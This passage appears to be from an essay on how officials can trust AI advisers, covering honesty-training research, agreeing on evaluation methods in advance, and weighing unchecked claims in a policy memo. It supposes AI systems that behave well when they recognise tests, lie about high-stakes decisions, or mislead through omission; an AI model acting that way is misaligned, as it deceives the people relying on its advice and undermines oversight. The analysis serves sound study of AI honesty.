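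The training changed the models' behaviour, but on the censorship questions the change was the same whether the training answers were true or false. People often treat a small lie as a sign of bad character, but this result suggests that the inference may not work for language models. It also gives less reason to hope that training on true answers will produce general honesty. However, the training covered only one narrow task, so broader training might do better.

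Broader training worked better in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). The Anthropic researchers tried several ways of making models honest in varied situations where the models state things they believe to be false. The methods that worked best included further training on general examples that discourage deception, and instructions that encourage honesty. This is some evidence that honesty can spread beyond the exact cases in training. But the researchers had to know when a model was lying, so their tests couldn't include questions to which nobody knows the answer.

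If the company could show that honesty had carried over in many such tests, the official could reasonably lower her 10% estimate. The tests would be better evidence about a system that has picked up bad habits than about a strategic one, because a strategic system might recognise the tests and behave well.

### Agreeing on a method before hearing its verdict

Even an honest and competent adviser is useless if people reject its advice whenever they dislike it. Forethought argues for choosing methods behind what it calls a "veil of ignorance", before anyone knows which side the methods will favour. At that point, people who sincerely hold a view should expect a good method to support it, so they have a reason to back the method. They may oppose it once they learn that it contradicts their view.

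Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, ran into this in 2026 when he asked two AI forecasting systems how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres, to slow AI development. FutureSearch's system gave 1% and Preseen's gave 2.2%. His own movement had just put a lot of money and energy into getting such a treaty.

He didn't accept the forecasts. He reasoned that the question was probably outside what these systems are good at, and noted that AI experts had sometimes beaten superforecasters on the future of AI. He also admitted that this looked bad, because in the same essay he worried that other people would be too stubborn to trust AI forecasters.

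I think his reason is only partly good. Experts did better at predicting how fast AI would improve, but whether two rival governments will sign a treaty is largely a question about diplomacy, where a forecaster who starts from base rates may do well. The forecasts also don't settle whether the campaign is worthwhile, since that depends on how much the campaign raises the chance of a treaty.

A campaigner could have avoided the problem by deciding beforehand how much weight to give the AI forecasts. Suppose she thinks the treaty has a 20% chance and has promised to give them half the weight. Their average is 1.6%, so she ends up at about 11%. If she thinks such systems are poor at questions about AI policy, she can choose a smaller weight, but she has to choose it before she knows whether she will like the forecast.

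A ministry that promises to follow the system's advice takes a risk if the system is dishonest because, in Sobel's terms, the promise makes a lie about the large decision more valuable. So the ministry and its critics should also agree on which honesty tests the system must pass and what evidence would release them from the promise. They could do this now for the dispute about averaging, while neither side knows what a second, independently built adviser will conclude.

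### How much still depends on the adviser's motives

Once the official has checked part of the memo, she needs to trust the rest only if it could change her decision. Suppose the forecasts she has tested imply that the network would save 300 lives a year in ordinary outbreaks and the stockpile 260. The memo adds 500 lives a year to the network's side for disasters worse than any on record. Without those 500, the network would still save more lives, so she doesn't have to trust the system about them.

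If the tested figures were 200 for the network and 260 for the stockpile, the recommendation would depend entirely on the unchecked claim. She could verify nine of the memo's ten pages, and her whole decision would still depend on the system's honesty.

Her calculation is also reliable only if the memo left out nothing important. A dishonest adviser can steer her with true statements by omitting one fact, such as a cheaper way to protect people that makes both projects a poor choice. She could pay a rival adviser for each serious omission it finds, but she would then depend partly on the rival's motives.

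For the unchecked part, the official needs what Carlsmith calls process-focused evaluation. She would ask how the company trained the system, what the company rewarded on questions without answers, and whether outsiders have tested the result, since she can't learn any of this from a good forecasting record.

She can at least estimate the expected cost of the remaining doubt. If a dishonest recommendation would cost the ministry $100 million, a 10% chance of one has an expected cost of $10 million, enough to justify paying a separate team to redo the analysis. If hidden checks reduce the chance to 2.5%, the expected cost falls to $2.5 million. But the lower figure applies to the averaging claim only if a system that was honest on the hidden checks is also honest when it knows nobody can check.
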